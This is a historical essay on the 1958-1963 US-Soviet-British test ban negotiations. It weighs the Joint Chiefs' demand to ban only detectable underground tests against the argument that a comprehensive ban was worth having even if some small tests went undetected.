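# How much verification is enough: the military significance of undetected small nuclear tests

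## Test bans, seismic signals and the dispute of 1963

A nuclear test ban is an agreement among states to stop setting off nuclear explosions, whether to try out a new weapon, check an old one or measure an explosion's effects. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a *comprehensive* test ban, which would cover every environment, including underground. In August 1963 they instead signed a narrower treaty that left underground testing legal, in large part because a small explosion deep in the ground might go unnoticed or be mistaken for an earthquake. Some American officials concluded that a treaty should forbid only what monitors can detect, while others thought a treaty was good enough if the tests it missed were too small, too slow or too risky to change the military balance.

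### Why states test, and what a ban takes away

The military's reason for testing, as General Lyman Lemnitzer gave it in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to President Kennedy, February 16* (1962), was that it increases "the military capability of US forces". In those years that mostly meant getting more explosive power out of a lighter warhead and learning how a nuclear explosion affects missiles and radars. Tests also reveal faults. *Nuclear Test Bans*, a National Academies survey from the mid-1980s, describes a thermonuclear device that no longer worked properly after a time in storage. A test revealed that the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had weakened the device's first stage more than its designers had calculated.

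A ban therefore slows the development of new designs. Both sides in the American debate accepted this, and supporters saw it as the purpose of a ban. A ban does less against a country that wants only a simple bomb, since Israel, as the National Academies note, apparently built a first-generation weapon without any test. Supporters thought it close to impossible to progress from such a weapon to advanced or thermonuclear ones without testing.

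Public pressure for a ban came instead from fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions in the air scatter downwind. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. A treaty that only moved testing underground would prevent most of the fallout but let the weapons programs continue.

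### What the ground reveals

The strength of a nuclear explosion is its *yield*, measured in kilotons (kt). A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. Bravo, at 15 megatons, equalled about a thousand Hiroshima bombs. The dispute over secret testing concerned far smaller tests, often of a few kilotons.

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space can be detected from a distance. Aircraft can collect debris from an atmospheric test, and acoustic sensors can pick up the blast. The sound of an underwater test carries a long way, and satellites can detect the X-rays from a test in space. An underground test that stays sealed produces none of these signals for a distant observer to detect. It does produce seismic waves that instruments in other countries can record, but earthquakes produce waves of the same general kind all year round.

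Seismologists grade these events by *seismic magnitude*, a logarithmic scale on which each whole step means a tenfold increase in the recorded motion. Treaty negotiators care about yield, and estimating it from magnitude requires knowing what the explosion went off in. In a memorandum of 16 February 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the American armed services, equated a magnitude of 4.0 with about 1 kt in granite, 2 kt in tuff (compacted volcanic ash) and 11 to 22 kt in alluvium (loose sand and gravel). A tester could muffle the signal further by firing the device in a large cavity, a technique known as decoupling. A treaty that set its limit at a given magnitude would therefore permit quite different yields in different places.

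*Detection* means noticing a signal and locating its source. *Identification* means establishing that the source was an explosion and, ultimately, a nuclear one. The main monitoring problem was that many events could be detected but not identified. In a joint statement of April 1962, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American and British governments acknowledged that in a great many cases their scientists could record a disturbance and find its probable epicentre but could not tell whether it was natural. According to the Chiefs' memorandum, the Air Force's monitoring office expected the planned network to record about 170 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union. Analysts would be able to confidently identify 20 of them as earthquakes. Of the other 150, half would show some sign of their depth, of varying reliability (great depth would rule out a drilled shaft), and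 half would show no sign of natural origin.

Those 20 confident cases rested on *first motion*. An explosion pushes outward, so the first wave to arrive is a compression in every direction. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If enough stations surround the event and the signal is clear of the background noise, a pull recorded at a single station is good evidence of an earthquake. Small events were hard to identify because the first movement of a faint signal is lost in the noise. Researchers later found other tests, such as comparing surface waves with waves that pass through the earth's interior, since explosions put much less of their energy into surface waves.

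A *detection threshold* is the smallest event that a monitoring system can pick up with a stated probability. The Air Force's office thought that an unclassified American network could reach magnitude 4.2 within six months and 4.0 within thirty. The threshold for identification is normally higher, because more of the signal has to be readable. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met at Geneva as the Conference of Experts and outlined a network of some 170 control posts. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they agreed that the network would identify and locate at least 90 percent of five-kiloton disturbances, but that identifying one-kiloton explosions would require unusually favorable conditions and unusually quiet stations nearby.

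*On-site inspection* was the remaining option for events that instruments could not identify. If stations recorded a shallow tremor of magnitude 4.3 in a region that rarely has earthquakes, for example, inspectors would travel to the estimated epicentre and look for a collapsed surface, traces of drilling and mining, or radioactive gas seeping out of the ground. In early 1963 American officials were considering search areas of 300 to 500 square kilometres for each visit.

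### From the moratorium to the Moscow treaty

The Conference of Experts finished its report in August 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower announced the next day that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and after one more round of tests that autumn, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing.

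The technical agreement did not last the winter. New American data, from underground tests held in the autumn of 1958, seemed to show that small explosions looked more like earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes to hide them among. Washington presented the data at Geneva in January 1959, and the Soviet delegation took this for a diversion. The Soviet scientists had a point, since the Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", as Burr and Montford recount. The work was highly classified, so the error went uncorrected for years. By then many people in Washington had concluded from the figures that nobody could police an underground ban.

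Eisenhower responded in early 1960 by proposing a treaty that would have prohibited underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, roughly 20 kt, and the Americans asked for about 20 inspections a year. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that everyone also refrain, without any controls, from tests below it. The two sides were negotiating how long that promise should last when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and the summit that was to settle the matter collapsed. In July the Soviet negotiators proposed three inspections a year.

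The moratorium had formally lapsed by this time. Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959, with notice, though neither side did so. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It set off the first explosion on 1 September and about thirty more within two or three months, one of them of at least 50 megatons. President John F. Kennedy ordered American underground tests to restart, and the first, on 15 September, had a yield of 2.6 kt. Atmospheric tests in the Pacific followed in April 1962. For later American debates, the episode was evidence that the Soviet government was willing to prepare a test series in secret while it negotiated, but the tests themselves were open and broke no treaty.

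In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The other banned all tests, with no exemption for those below a certain seismic magnitude. Earlier American proposals would have left undetectable explosions legal, except during temporary moratoria, but this draft would have made them violations. The Soviet Union rejected both drafts.

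After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reopened the question of how many inspections a test ban should allow. He wrote to Kennedy in December that he would accept two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. American, Soviet and, later, British diplomats met ten times in January 1963 but failed to close the gap. The record of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva shows that the American delegate, Charles Stelle, told the committee some weeks later that Washington had offered to come down to seven. The Soviet offer stayed at three and the American demand at seven. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, though by the National Academies' account neither leader felt secure enough at home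 to propose it.

The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, which seems a small difference to lose a treaty over. The Chiefs counted 150 unidentified events a year, of which three inspections would sample 2 percent and seven just under 5 percent. The earlier American request for 12 to 20 inspections had rested on inspecting a fifth of the suspicious events, which would mean 30 inspections for 150 events. ACDA, the government's arms control agency, answered that geography and intelligence would clear many of the 150 without an inspection, so a few inspections would achieve more than these percentages imply. Either way, seven had no special technical basis and was, like three, a bargaining position. The two sides also disagreed on how many automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would host (it offered three, and the United States wanted eight to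 ten) and on how an inspection team would work once it arrived.

Khrushchev objected to foreigners on Soviet soil in any number. He called inspection a cover for espionage, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections and proposed to ban tests everywhere except underground. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days. The foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, and the treaty came into force on 10 October.

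The treaty that the three powers signed in 1963 provided for no inspections because each side could monitor the air, the sea and space with its own instruments. According to the JFK Library's history of the treaty, excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The argument over undetected small tests had been about a comprehensive ban, so the treaty left it unresolved. Underground tests remained legal, and nobody had to decide whether a secret 2-kt explosion under the Urals would matter.

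### Who had a say

Kennedy wanted a comprehensive ban chiefly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons; in March 1963 he said publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. William Foster ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which drafted the American proposals and argued that a modest quota of inspections was enough to deter cheating. General Maxwell Taylor chaired the Joint Chiefs, who distrusted Soviet promises and wanted any treaty to allow tests below the detection threshold. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, disagreed with the Chiefs and thought a comprehensive ban would probably favor the United States, which was ahead in most kinds of warhead. His director of research, Harold Brown, had run the Livermore weapons laboratory and advised the American delegation in Geneva. The Atomic Energy Commission under Glenn Seaborg built and tested the warheads,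 and also hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had led that commission under Eisenhower and had argued in 1959 for leaving underground tests out of the treaty until someone solved the monitoring problem.

Most of these men, or their deputies, met in the Committee of Principals, the government's senior group on arms control. In March 1959 Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, had told the committee that the United States might have to live with an imperfect detection system, and that Eisenhower asked only for "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone objected that this was a new concept. Two State Department officials replied that it had been part of the government's thinking from the start, because nobody had ever expected to detect every test.

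The word "reasonable" does not specify a yield or a number of tests. A seismologist could estimate which tests the network would miss, and a weapons designer could estimate what an adversary might learn from them, but those estimates do not determine how much hidden progress a country should accept in return for a treaty. Kennedy had to make that judgment, but he could not make it alone because ratification required two-thirds of the Senate. Burr and Montford think that hostile testimony from the Joint Chiefs would have doomed any treaty there.

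## The case for banning only the tests that can be detected

In mid-February 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's draft negotiating position before the Committee of Principals discussed it with Kennedy. The agency proposed to ban every nuclear test and to rely mainly on American and British seismic stations, which would eventually detect events down to about magnitude 4.0. In a memorandum that Taylor sent to McNamara on 16 February, the Chiefs replied that below this level the treaty would amount to "an unpoliced moratorium". They wanted the treaty to "proscribe only those tests which the detection system is capable of detecting" and to authorize the rest.

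The word *moratorium* reminded the Chiefs of the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, which had rested on trust, and of how it ended. A ban on tests that nobody could detect looked to them like the same arrangement in the form of a treaty. According to the State Department's *List of Documents*, Seaborg also wrote to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, in October 1961 to oppose another uncontrolled moratorium.

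The Chiefs were asking for a return to the recent American policy of banning only detectable tests. Eisenhower's 1960 proposal and the draft treaty of April 1961 both included a threshold. When the administration considered dropping it in the spring of 1962, Deputy Secretary of Defense Gilpatric, in *Letter from Gilpatric to Fisher, March 16*, counted this among the "substantial concessions" to the Soviet side.

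### Why a gap would favor the Soviet Union

By April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had turned this objection into a case against the whole treaty. In memorandum JCSM-327-63 to McNamara, they wrote that the Soviet Union could use secret underground tests to develop nuclear weapons for use on land and under water, and warheads to shoot down incoming missiles, while the United States, which would be keeping the rules, could not. They argued that if the Soviet Union alone acquired an effective missile defense, it could put much more military pressure on the West. The Chiefs had no objection in principle to a "fully effective" ban, but they considered any treaty without a threshold below which the United States might legally test to be against the national interest "at this time".

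Taken together, the February and April memoranda rest on four premises:

1. The United States would keep the treaty, while the Soviet Union could cheat and probably would.
2. Tests too small to detect are still useful, and the gains from them accumulate.
3. Nobody can forecast what those tests might discover.
4. A gap that both sides know about invites the cheater to use it.

If all four are true, a ban on every test would stop small American tests but not small Soviet ones. Allowing small tests would not stop the Soviet ones either, but the United States could then match them.

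The Chiefs largely took the difference between the two countries for granted. They had reason to, because an American test program needs money from Congress and employs many people who are free to talk to reporters. The Soviet government had neither problem, but its ability to hide a test did not mean it would decide to break a treaty.

The February memorandum's strongest argument is that the Soviet Union could exploit known gaps in monitoring. ACDA expected to rule out some suspicious events by their location. The Chiefs answered that treating Arctic events as above suspicion would invite the Soviet Union to test there. Difficult terrain makes a test unlikely only if nobody is trying to hide one. Similarly, once Soviet designers know what size of explosion the network misses, they have a reason to plan experiments of that size, provided they can learn enough from them to justify the trouble.

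The Chiefs cited a consensus in the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission that tests below 3 kt were enough to study most of the important principles of weapon design. They also objected to ACDA's idea of a clause against withdrawing in the first three years, since the United States would remain bound even if the treaty was working badly. But on 27 February, according to the State Department's list, a government committee that had been reviewing Soviet tests concluded that Soviet advances in weapons below a megaton had no major military significance. The Soviets had not needed to hide those tests, so secret tests would have had to achieve more under worse conditions to matter militarily. However, the committee was judging past tests, while the Chiefs were worried about years of future ones.

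The April memorandum also argues from ignorance. Because the United States could not detect or analyze small Soviet tests, the Chiefs wrote, it did not know how advanced Soviet low-yield weapons were. Some leading American scientists suspected that Soviet designers already had techniques unknown in the West. This suspicion is difficult to answer with evidence, because a country that runs no small tests and a country that hides them well look the same from outside. It is also difficult to say how sensitive a detection network would need to be, because even one ten times as sensitive would miss some smaller explosions and leave the same suspicion.

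### Loper's dissent

In March 1961, the scientist James Fisk sent John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, a fourteen-member panel's report on the monitoring system then under negotiation (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*). General Herbert Loper, the Defense Department's assistant secretary-level adviser on atomic energy, accepted the first six sections, which covered matters such as what the system would detect and what evasion would cost. He rejected the seventh, on how continued or secret testing would affect the two countries' forces. He and his colleagues could therefore disagree about the treaty even though they agreed on which tests the system would miss.

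The panel compared unlimited testing by both countries, no testing by either, and a ban that the United States obeyed while the Soviet Union evaded it as far as technology allowed. It expected one-sided evasion to improve the Soviet Union's ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, compared with unlimited testing. How much this mattered depended on how large a margin the American deterrent had.

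Loper replied that without accurate intelligence on Soviet first-strike capabilities, measuring "the actual margin of safety is impossible". He saw better warheads as insurance against that ignorance. He also warned against regarding the nuclear stalemate as static, because a country that developed an effective missile defense would be well on its way to strategic superiority. He concluded that, from a strictly military standpoint, one-sided evasion was the best of the three cases for the Soviet Union and the worst for the United States. The Chiefs endorsed his views two days after the panel reported, and complained that the panel had given too little weight to a major breakthrough by either side.

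The panel shared part of the worry, since it thought "important surprises" were possible in tactical warheads. It was more sceptical about missile defense, finding that the critical problems lay outside nuclear explosives and that good solutions were unlikely. This weakens the most alarming example in the Chiefs' April memorandum. Loper's point about the margin of safety is stronger, but if the margin is unknown, lawful Soviet tests could also erode it. His ranking of the three cases also assumed Soviet evasion on the largest feasible scale, in outer space as well as underground.

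McCloy took the same report as support for another serious attempt at a treaty. In *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, he conceded that a determined evader could probably get past the instruments, but added that the extra effort would make conventional intelligence more likely to detect the evasion. He judged the risks "worth taking". Loper had considered only the military standpoint, whereas McCloy also considered the spread of nuclear weapons, relations with allies and the possibility of later agreements.

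### What an exemption would give up

The choice between a comprehensive ban and a ban with an exemption for small tests can be written as a rough comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the Soviet Union would secretly run small tests under a comprehensive ban. Let *L* be the American loss if only the Soviet Union runs them, compared with both countries running them. Let *B* be the American benefit if neither country does, again compared with both. Considering only the two countries, the comprehensive ban is better for the United States when

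(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

The Chiefs in effect put *p* close to 1. The left side is then close to zero, and the exemption is the better choice even if *L* is quite small. At even odds of cheating, the comprehensive ban is better whenever *B* is larger than *L*. An exemption also changes Soviet behavior, because a government that might have refrained from small tests, out of caution or because it had little to gain, can now run as many as it likes. If the Soviet Union would mostly have complied with a comprehensive ban, the exemption leads to the Soviet tests it was meant to guard against.

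The comparison so far leaves out every other country. When Rusk testified in March 1963, at the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), he named the spread of nuclear weapons as perhaps the most important danger of continued testing. A comprehensive ban would restrain the small tests of any country that joined it. Secret Soviet tests would not undo this restraint as long as they stayed secret. If *G* stands for that benefit, the condition becomes

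*G* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

A comprehensive ban can be the better choice even if the Soviets are certain to cheat, provided that *L* is smaller than *G*. So the Chiefs needed to show both that undetected tests would happen and that the loss from them would be large.

Taken literally, the Chiefs' rule ignores the size of that loss. It exempts both a single one-kiloton experiment and a long series of much larger muffled explosions, because the network would miss both. If seismologists improved the network until it missed only explosions of a few tons, the rule would still exempt those. The Chiefs did not think all undetected tests were equally harmful, since both memoranda discuss at length the weapons that small tests might produce. Their rule is therefore a shortcut that works if the tests a country can hide are worth conducting in secret, which someone has to establish separately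 for each level of detection.

### McCone's different complaint

Some of the opposition to a test ban had little to do with cheating. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, mentioned clandestine testing only in passing. His main concern was that if both countries complied with the ban, the Soviet Union would preserve its lead in warheads of 13 to 100 megatons, and the United States would be unable to finish developing designs from its last test series. Those designs promised three to five times the yield of existing warheads at the same weight. McCone expected the United States to have far more long-range missiles, but he also expected the Soviet Union to protect its own missile sites against comparatively small American warheads. He dated the draft 2 July 1963, and it is not known whether he sent a final version to McNamara.

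McCone objected to freezing the nuclear competition at that moment. A better seismic network would not have met his objection, and neither would a threshold, because no country can test a 25-megaton warhead below magnitude 4.0. His argument was limited by his own doubt that the very large Soviet warheads would be useful against hardened American missile sites.

The Chiefs' April memorandum follows some of the same reasoning. It describes the Soviet lead in very large weapons and asserts that only an energetic test program "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead in every area. This is hard to reconcile with the Chiefs' stated willingness to accept a fully effective ban, which would have ended the testing they considered necessary. At least part of their opposition would probably have remained even if the monitoring problem had been solved.

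### Why the Chiefs supported the Moscow treaty

Khrushchev's July proposal removed the objection about small underground tests, because the Soviet Union would gain no special advantage from being able to hide tests that both countries were free to run. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) therefore dropped the demand for on-site inspection. It still called such a treaty militarily disadvantageous and said that only overriding nonmilitary considerations could justify it.

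The July memorandum also departed from the rule the Chiefs had set in February. They believed the Soviet Union could probably conduct some tests undetected in the prohibited environments, including kiloton-size tests underwater and an occasional very large one in outer space. Under the February rule, the treaty should have permitted whatever the monitors could not detect there. The Chiefs decided against asking for thresholds below which tests would be allowed, because they thought these would be impractical and lead to "endless argument" over whether a test had exceeded them. A Soviet test might exceed the limit without the United States being able to prove it.

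An underground threshold would have raised the same difficulty. The accuser would have to prove the size of a nuclear explosion, which cannot be determined from seismic magnitude alone, and not just that it took place, as under a comprehensive ban. The Chiefs did not apply their July reasoning to the underground threshold they had been demanding since February.

The Chiefs replaced the February rule with a standard close to the one Rusk had given the Senate in March: whether secret progress would significantly harm the relative military strength of the United States. On 16 July they had "reasonable doubt" that the proposed treaty would meet this standard. By 12 August they had decided that it did. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* described possible Soviet gains from cheating as "a relatively minor factor" in the military balance if the United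 States maintained adequate safeguards. They asked for a vigorous underground test program, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring.

Soviet opportunities to cheat had hardly changed in those four weeks. The Chiefs now had a final text, which allowed withdrawal on 90 days' notice, and they had consulted the civilian departments about its political effects. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, Taylor (1963) asked whether the treaty would restrain the arms race, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China. He also asked whether the United States could convince the world of a violation without revealing its detection system or intelligence. In August the Chiefs concluded that the possible political gains offset the technical disadvantages. Their main remaining concern was that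 the treaty might make the West complacent.

The Chiefs themselves expected that the bargain, by allowing underground testing, would let the Soviet Union eventually overcome any American lead in low-yield tactical weapons, although at considerable expense. In April they had opposed a comprehensive ban partly because secret tests might let the Soviets make progress in the same field. *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought that a vigorous underground program would make the treaty likely to set back peace. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, concludes that the treaty "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development". But the 1963 treaty permitted underground tests of every size, including those that monitors could easily detect. The exemption that the Chiefs had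 wanted in February would have covered only small tests, so it would have given up much less.

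## The case for accepting that some small tests go undetected

The Chiefs judged a comprehensive ban by what the Soviet Union could get away with under it, while supporters wanted to compare it with having no ban, which in 1962 meant that both countries would go on testing weapons of every size. On that comparison, a treaty could give a cheating Soviet Union an unfair advantage and still leave the United States safer than having no treaty would.

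McCloy made this point to Kennedy in March 1961, when he passed on the Fisk panel's report. He wrote that a first step in arms control was risky, but that there were "also real risks in not taking the first step". He thought the United States might well have to end the moratorium and resume testing if the talks did not make reasonable progress. If the talks failed, the Soviet Union could therefore test openly and at any size, rather than only in secret.

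### The Foster–Brown study

The most explicit version of the argument comes from a study that Foster's agency, ACDA, commissioned jointly with Harold Brown at the Pentagon. In *Trump's Nuclear Test Would Risk Everything to Gain Nothing*, the political scientist Justin Key Canfil (2020) describes a copy from Gerald Ford's presidential library. The study conceded much to the Chiefs. It considered the case in which the Soviet Union was certain to cheat, and it reported a near-consensus among senior defense officials that secret low-yield tests would substantially improve Soviet tactical weapons, which are generally smaller and meant for the battlefield. The Defense Department believed, "without being certain", that American tactical weapons were better, so the United States stood to lose an advantage.

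The study argued that this loss would not matter much. Once both sides have tactical weapons, it said, "differences in quality appear to make very much less difference", because either side can easily use a bigger weapon. If Soviet artillery had a more efficient one-kiloton shell, for example, an American commander could reply with five kilotons. Strategic weapons, which are mostly much larger and which each country relied on to deter the other, mattered more. Without a ban, the Soviet Union might catch up in these as well. The study concluded that a ban was in the American interest even if the Soviet Union cheated, and Canfil reports that Kennedy agreed.

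This reasoning holds only if small hidden tests are of little use for strategic weapons. Seaborg gave some support for this in a November 1961 letter to Kennedy, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Many of the tests needed for missile defense, and for getting warheads past an enemy's defenses, involved large yields, and he wrote that such tests were impossible underground or possible "only slowly, with great difficulty". Seaborg was arguing for American tests in the atmosphere, but a Soviet cheater would have had the same problem.

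Canfil doesn't date the study, but if Kennedy read it, it must come from the two years after ACDA opened in September 1961. In late July 1962 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, sent him a paper by McNamara on the military balance "With and Without a Test Ban". McNamara's department also drafted several papers on a test ban in the summer of 1963. Either could be connected with the study, but this is unproven.

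Canfil says that ACDA admitted it could detect only tests above 20 kt, but that figure was an estimate for one network and one kind of rock. It matches what Franklin Long, an ACDA scientist, told Kennedy on 30 July 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*. Long put the capability of the reduced network then under discussion at "20 KT in tuff", against 1 kt for the much larger Geneva system. By February 1963 the Air Force hoped to get down to about 2 kt in tuff. If the study's conclusion held for secret tests as large as 20 kt, it would hold more easily for a network that missed only smaller ones.

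Canfil also uses the study to explain why Kennedy pursued the limited treaty of 1963. But a hidden 10-kt explosion in a Soviet shaft would not have violated that treaty. The study's argument about cheating below a seismic threshold applies only to a comprehensive ban.

### Why a country that is ahead might want a freeze

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff summarized the supporters' case before rejecting it. Supporters, they wrote, believed that a ban would let the United States "hold its nuclear technological superiority" and would reduce the dangers of proliferation and a continuing arms race. The terms *L* and *G* from the previous section help to show how these claims fit together. *L* is the American loss if only the Soviet Union runs small tests, and *G* is the benefit of restraining other countries. Let *D* be the benefit to the United States of stopping large Soviet tests, and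 *F* the value of the large American tests it gives up. If the Soviet Union is certain to cheat with small tests, a comprehensive ban is still better than unlimited testing when

*D* − *F* + *G* > *L*.

A country that is ahead has reason to expect *D* to be larger than *F* under a freeze. Its rival still has the most important improvements left to make, while its own next improvement may add little to weapons that already meet its needs. A country that is behind has reason to expect the opposite.

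Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* gives the United States more than 6,000 warheads that year and the Soviet Union about 300. A test ban can preserve only a lead in design, because it doesn't stop a country from building more copies of a warhead it has already tested, or larger rockets to carry them. Seaborg's letter suggests that a ban would preserve a design lead fairly well. He told Kennedy that during the three-year moratorium the American laboratories had taken the data from their last test series about as far as they could, and that in most areas they could make little further progress without new experiments.

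The lead might also have been short-lived. In an October 1961 study, the Chiefs expected American military superiority to last through 1963, according to a paper by their chairman that Blouin and Ingelido (1962) circulated in *Memorandum from the Secretaries to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, April 24*. This was a reason to sign soon for someone who wanted to freeze the lead.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, made an argument that did not depend on an American lead. At a meeting of the Committee of Principals in November 1961, he said that the United States did not have to match the Soviet Union in every kind of nuclear technology, only to have what it needed for its security. In 1964 he and Herbert York, another former government science adviser, went further in *Scientific American*. According to a newspaper summary that the CIA (1964) kept on file, they considered a further buildup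 of weapons virtually meaningless because no military effort could any longer make a nation safe.

Wiesner's argument and the Foster–Brown argument both support a ban, but they are hard to use together. If each country can already destroy the other, secret Soviet tests do little harm, so *L* is small, but stopping the large Soviet tests also does little good, so *D* is small too. The case for a ban then rests mostly on slowing the arms race in general and on the ban's effect on other countries.

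### Countries without the bomb

At the White House meeting of 30 July 1962, McNamara estimated that sixteen countries would join the four nuclear powers within ten years. A country would need three to seven years to get a weapon after deciding to build one. Paul Nitze, one of his assistant secretaries, reviewed the prospects of China, Sweden, India, Japan, Australia and South Africa, and added that the pressure for nuclear weapons in Germany and Italy was very great. He also expected the cost of building them to fall drastically after ten years if the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing and improving their own.

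So a ban could slow proliferation by stopping its members from testing, and it might also keep the superpowers from making the technology cheaper for everyone else. A few secret Soviet tests would presumably lower the cost less than two large open programs would. McCloy added the political argument that, although a test ban was "certainly not sufficient in itself", other agreements against the spread of weapons would have little chance while the existing nuclear powers were testing.

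According to the National Security Archive, the staff of Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had already asked the CIA in 1957 about the connection between testing and the spread of weapons. Foster was still making that connection after the limited treaty. According to ACDA's own history, he recommended another attempt at a comprehensive ban in November 1964, a month after China's first test, because a treaty might force India, Israel, Sweden and others to decide.

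McNamara's forecast was far too high. Over the next ten years, even without a comprehensive ban, only China tested a first nuclear weapon, although Israel apparently built one without testing. Either fewer countries wanted the bomb than McNamara thought, or other things held them back, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The benefit of a comprehensive ban was probably smaller than his figure of sixteen countries suggests. A ban would also have done little about China, which refused to join even the limited treaty.

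### What cheating would cost

A secret test program would have been slow and awkward. American laboratories found underground testing difficult even in Nevada, where they did not have to hide it. Seaborg told the Principals in November 1961 that the work had gone much more slowly than expected and had produced much poorer measurements than atmospheric testing. According to his letter, engineers were trying to dig holes up to 2,000 feet deep and 36 inches wide, and after one explosion they had dug for almost two months to get an adequate radioactive sample. Soviet engineers would have had to do the same work in secret. Seaborg assumed, however, that the methods would improve, and American laboratories went on to test underground for three decades.

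At the July 1962 meeting Leland Haworth, another member of the Atomic Energy Commission, said he was less concerned with the results of any one secret test than with the effect of cheating on the laboratories. Scientists who know they can try out new ideas will keep working on them. If the Soviet Union then abruptly left the treaty, it would have a stock of designs ready for larger tests. Even so, Haworth concluded that the Soviets "could achieve no decisive technical advance by cheating".

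The cheater also had to worry about being caught. Kennedy seems to have shared Eisenhower's aim of a reasonable deterrent. In a conversation of 1 August 1962, transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001), he said he had understood from the new seismic research that cheating would hardly be worthwhile and that "there would be quite a risk" in it. When Bundy reminded him that the Soviets could always run smaller tests, Kennedy answered that this was why he insisted on international inspection. He also understood that McNamara now thought six inspections a year would protect American interests, instead of the 12 to 20 the government was asking for. So Kennedy was willing to miss some tests, but he wanted Soviet planners to be unsure which ones would be missed.

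In September 1963, Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, indirectly addressed what the Soviet Union would lose if it were caught cheating. In the Senate debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he argued that the Soviet Union kept the treaties that served its interests, and he listed its likely interests in this one. He said Soviet scientists probably believed they had reached rough parity with the United States in many critical areas. The Cuban crisis had frightened Soviet leaders, and a slower arms race would free money for consumer goods. Moscow had also worsened its quarrel with China by signing, which made little sense if it planned to break the treaty. A violation that became public would have put most of these interests at risk and freed the United States to test again.

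Fulbright was defending the limited treaty, as was McNamara when he testified in August. According to *Defense*, Time magazine's report on the hearings, McNamara argued that the United States could almost certainly detect any Soviet test "of a size worth conducting". If that had also been true of underground tests, the Chiefs' objection to a comprehensive ban would have failed. But the two sides disagreed about which underground tests were worth conducting.

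### Was there a lead, and did tactical weapons matter?

The argument for a freeze depended heavily on when the freeze took place. The Principals met in November 1961, shortly after a large series of Soviet tests. Harlan Cleveland of the State Department observed that the American position had rested on the assumption that the United States was far enough ahead to stop testing. Seaborg had just told the meeting that in some aspects of thermonuclear technology the Soviets seemed to have caught up with and "perhaps even surpassed" the United States. Foster himself said that limits on testing might no longer be in the American interest. Seaborg was still willing to freeze the technology where it stood, but he worried that the Soviets would use the treaty's early years to prepare another test series.

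By the summer of 1963 most officials were confident again. Fulbright told the Senate that every witness before his committee except the physicist Edward Teller thought that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. But the overall lead did not necessarily extend to every field. McCone denied that the United States had a lead to freeze in very large warheads. In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff named other fields in which the Soviet Union might have less need of atmospheric tests: missile defense, ways to penetrate it and some of the effects of nuclear explosions. In these fields *F* could be larger than *D*, and a freeze would hurt the United States even if nobody cheated.

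McNamara answered that the United States could close most of the gap in large warheads without testing. Time quotes him as saying it could develop a 50- to 60-megaton weapon for the B-52 bomber from what it already knew. If he was right, the Soviet lead in bombs of that size existed mainly because the United States had chosen not to build them. His answer did not address McCone's concern about missiles, which needed more explosive power at the same weight.

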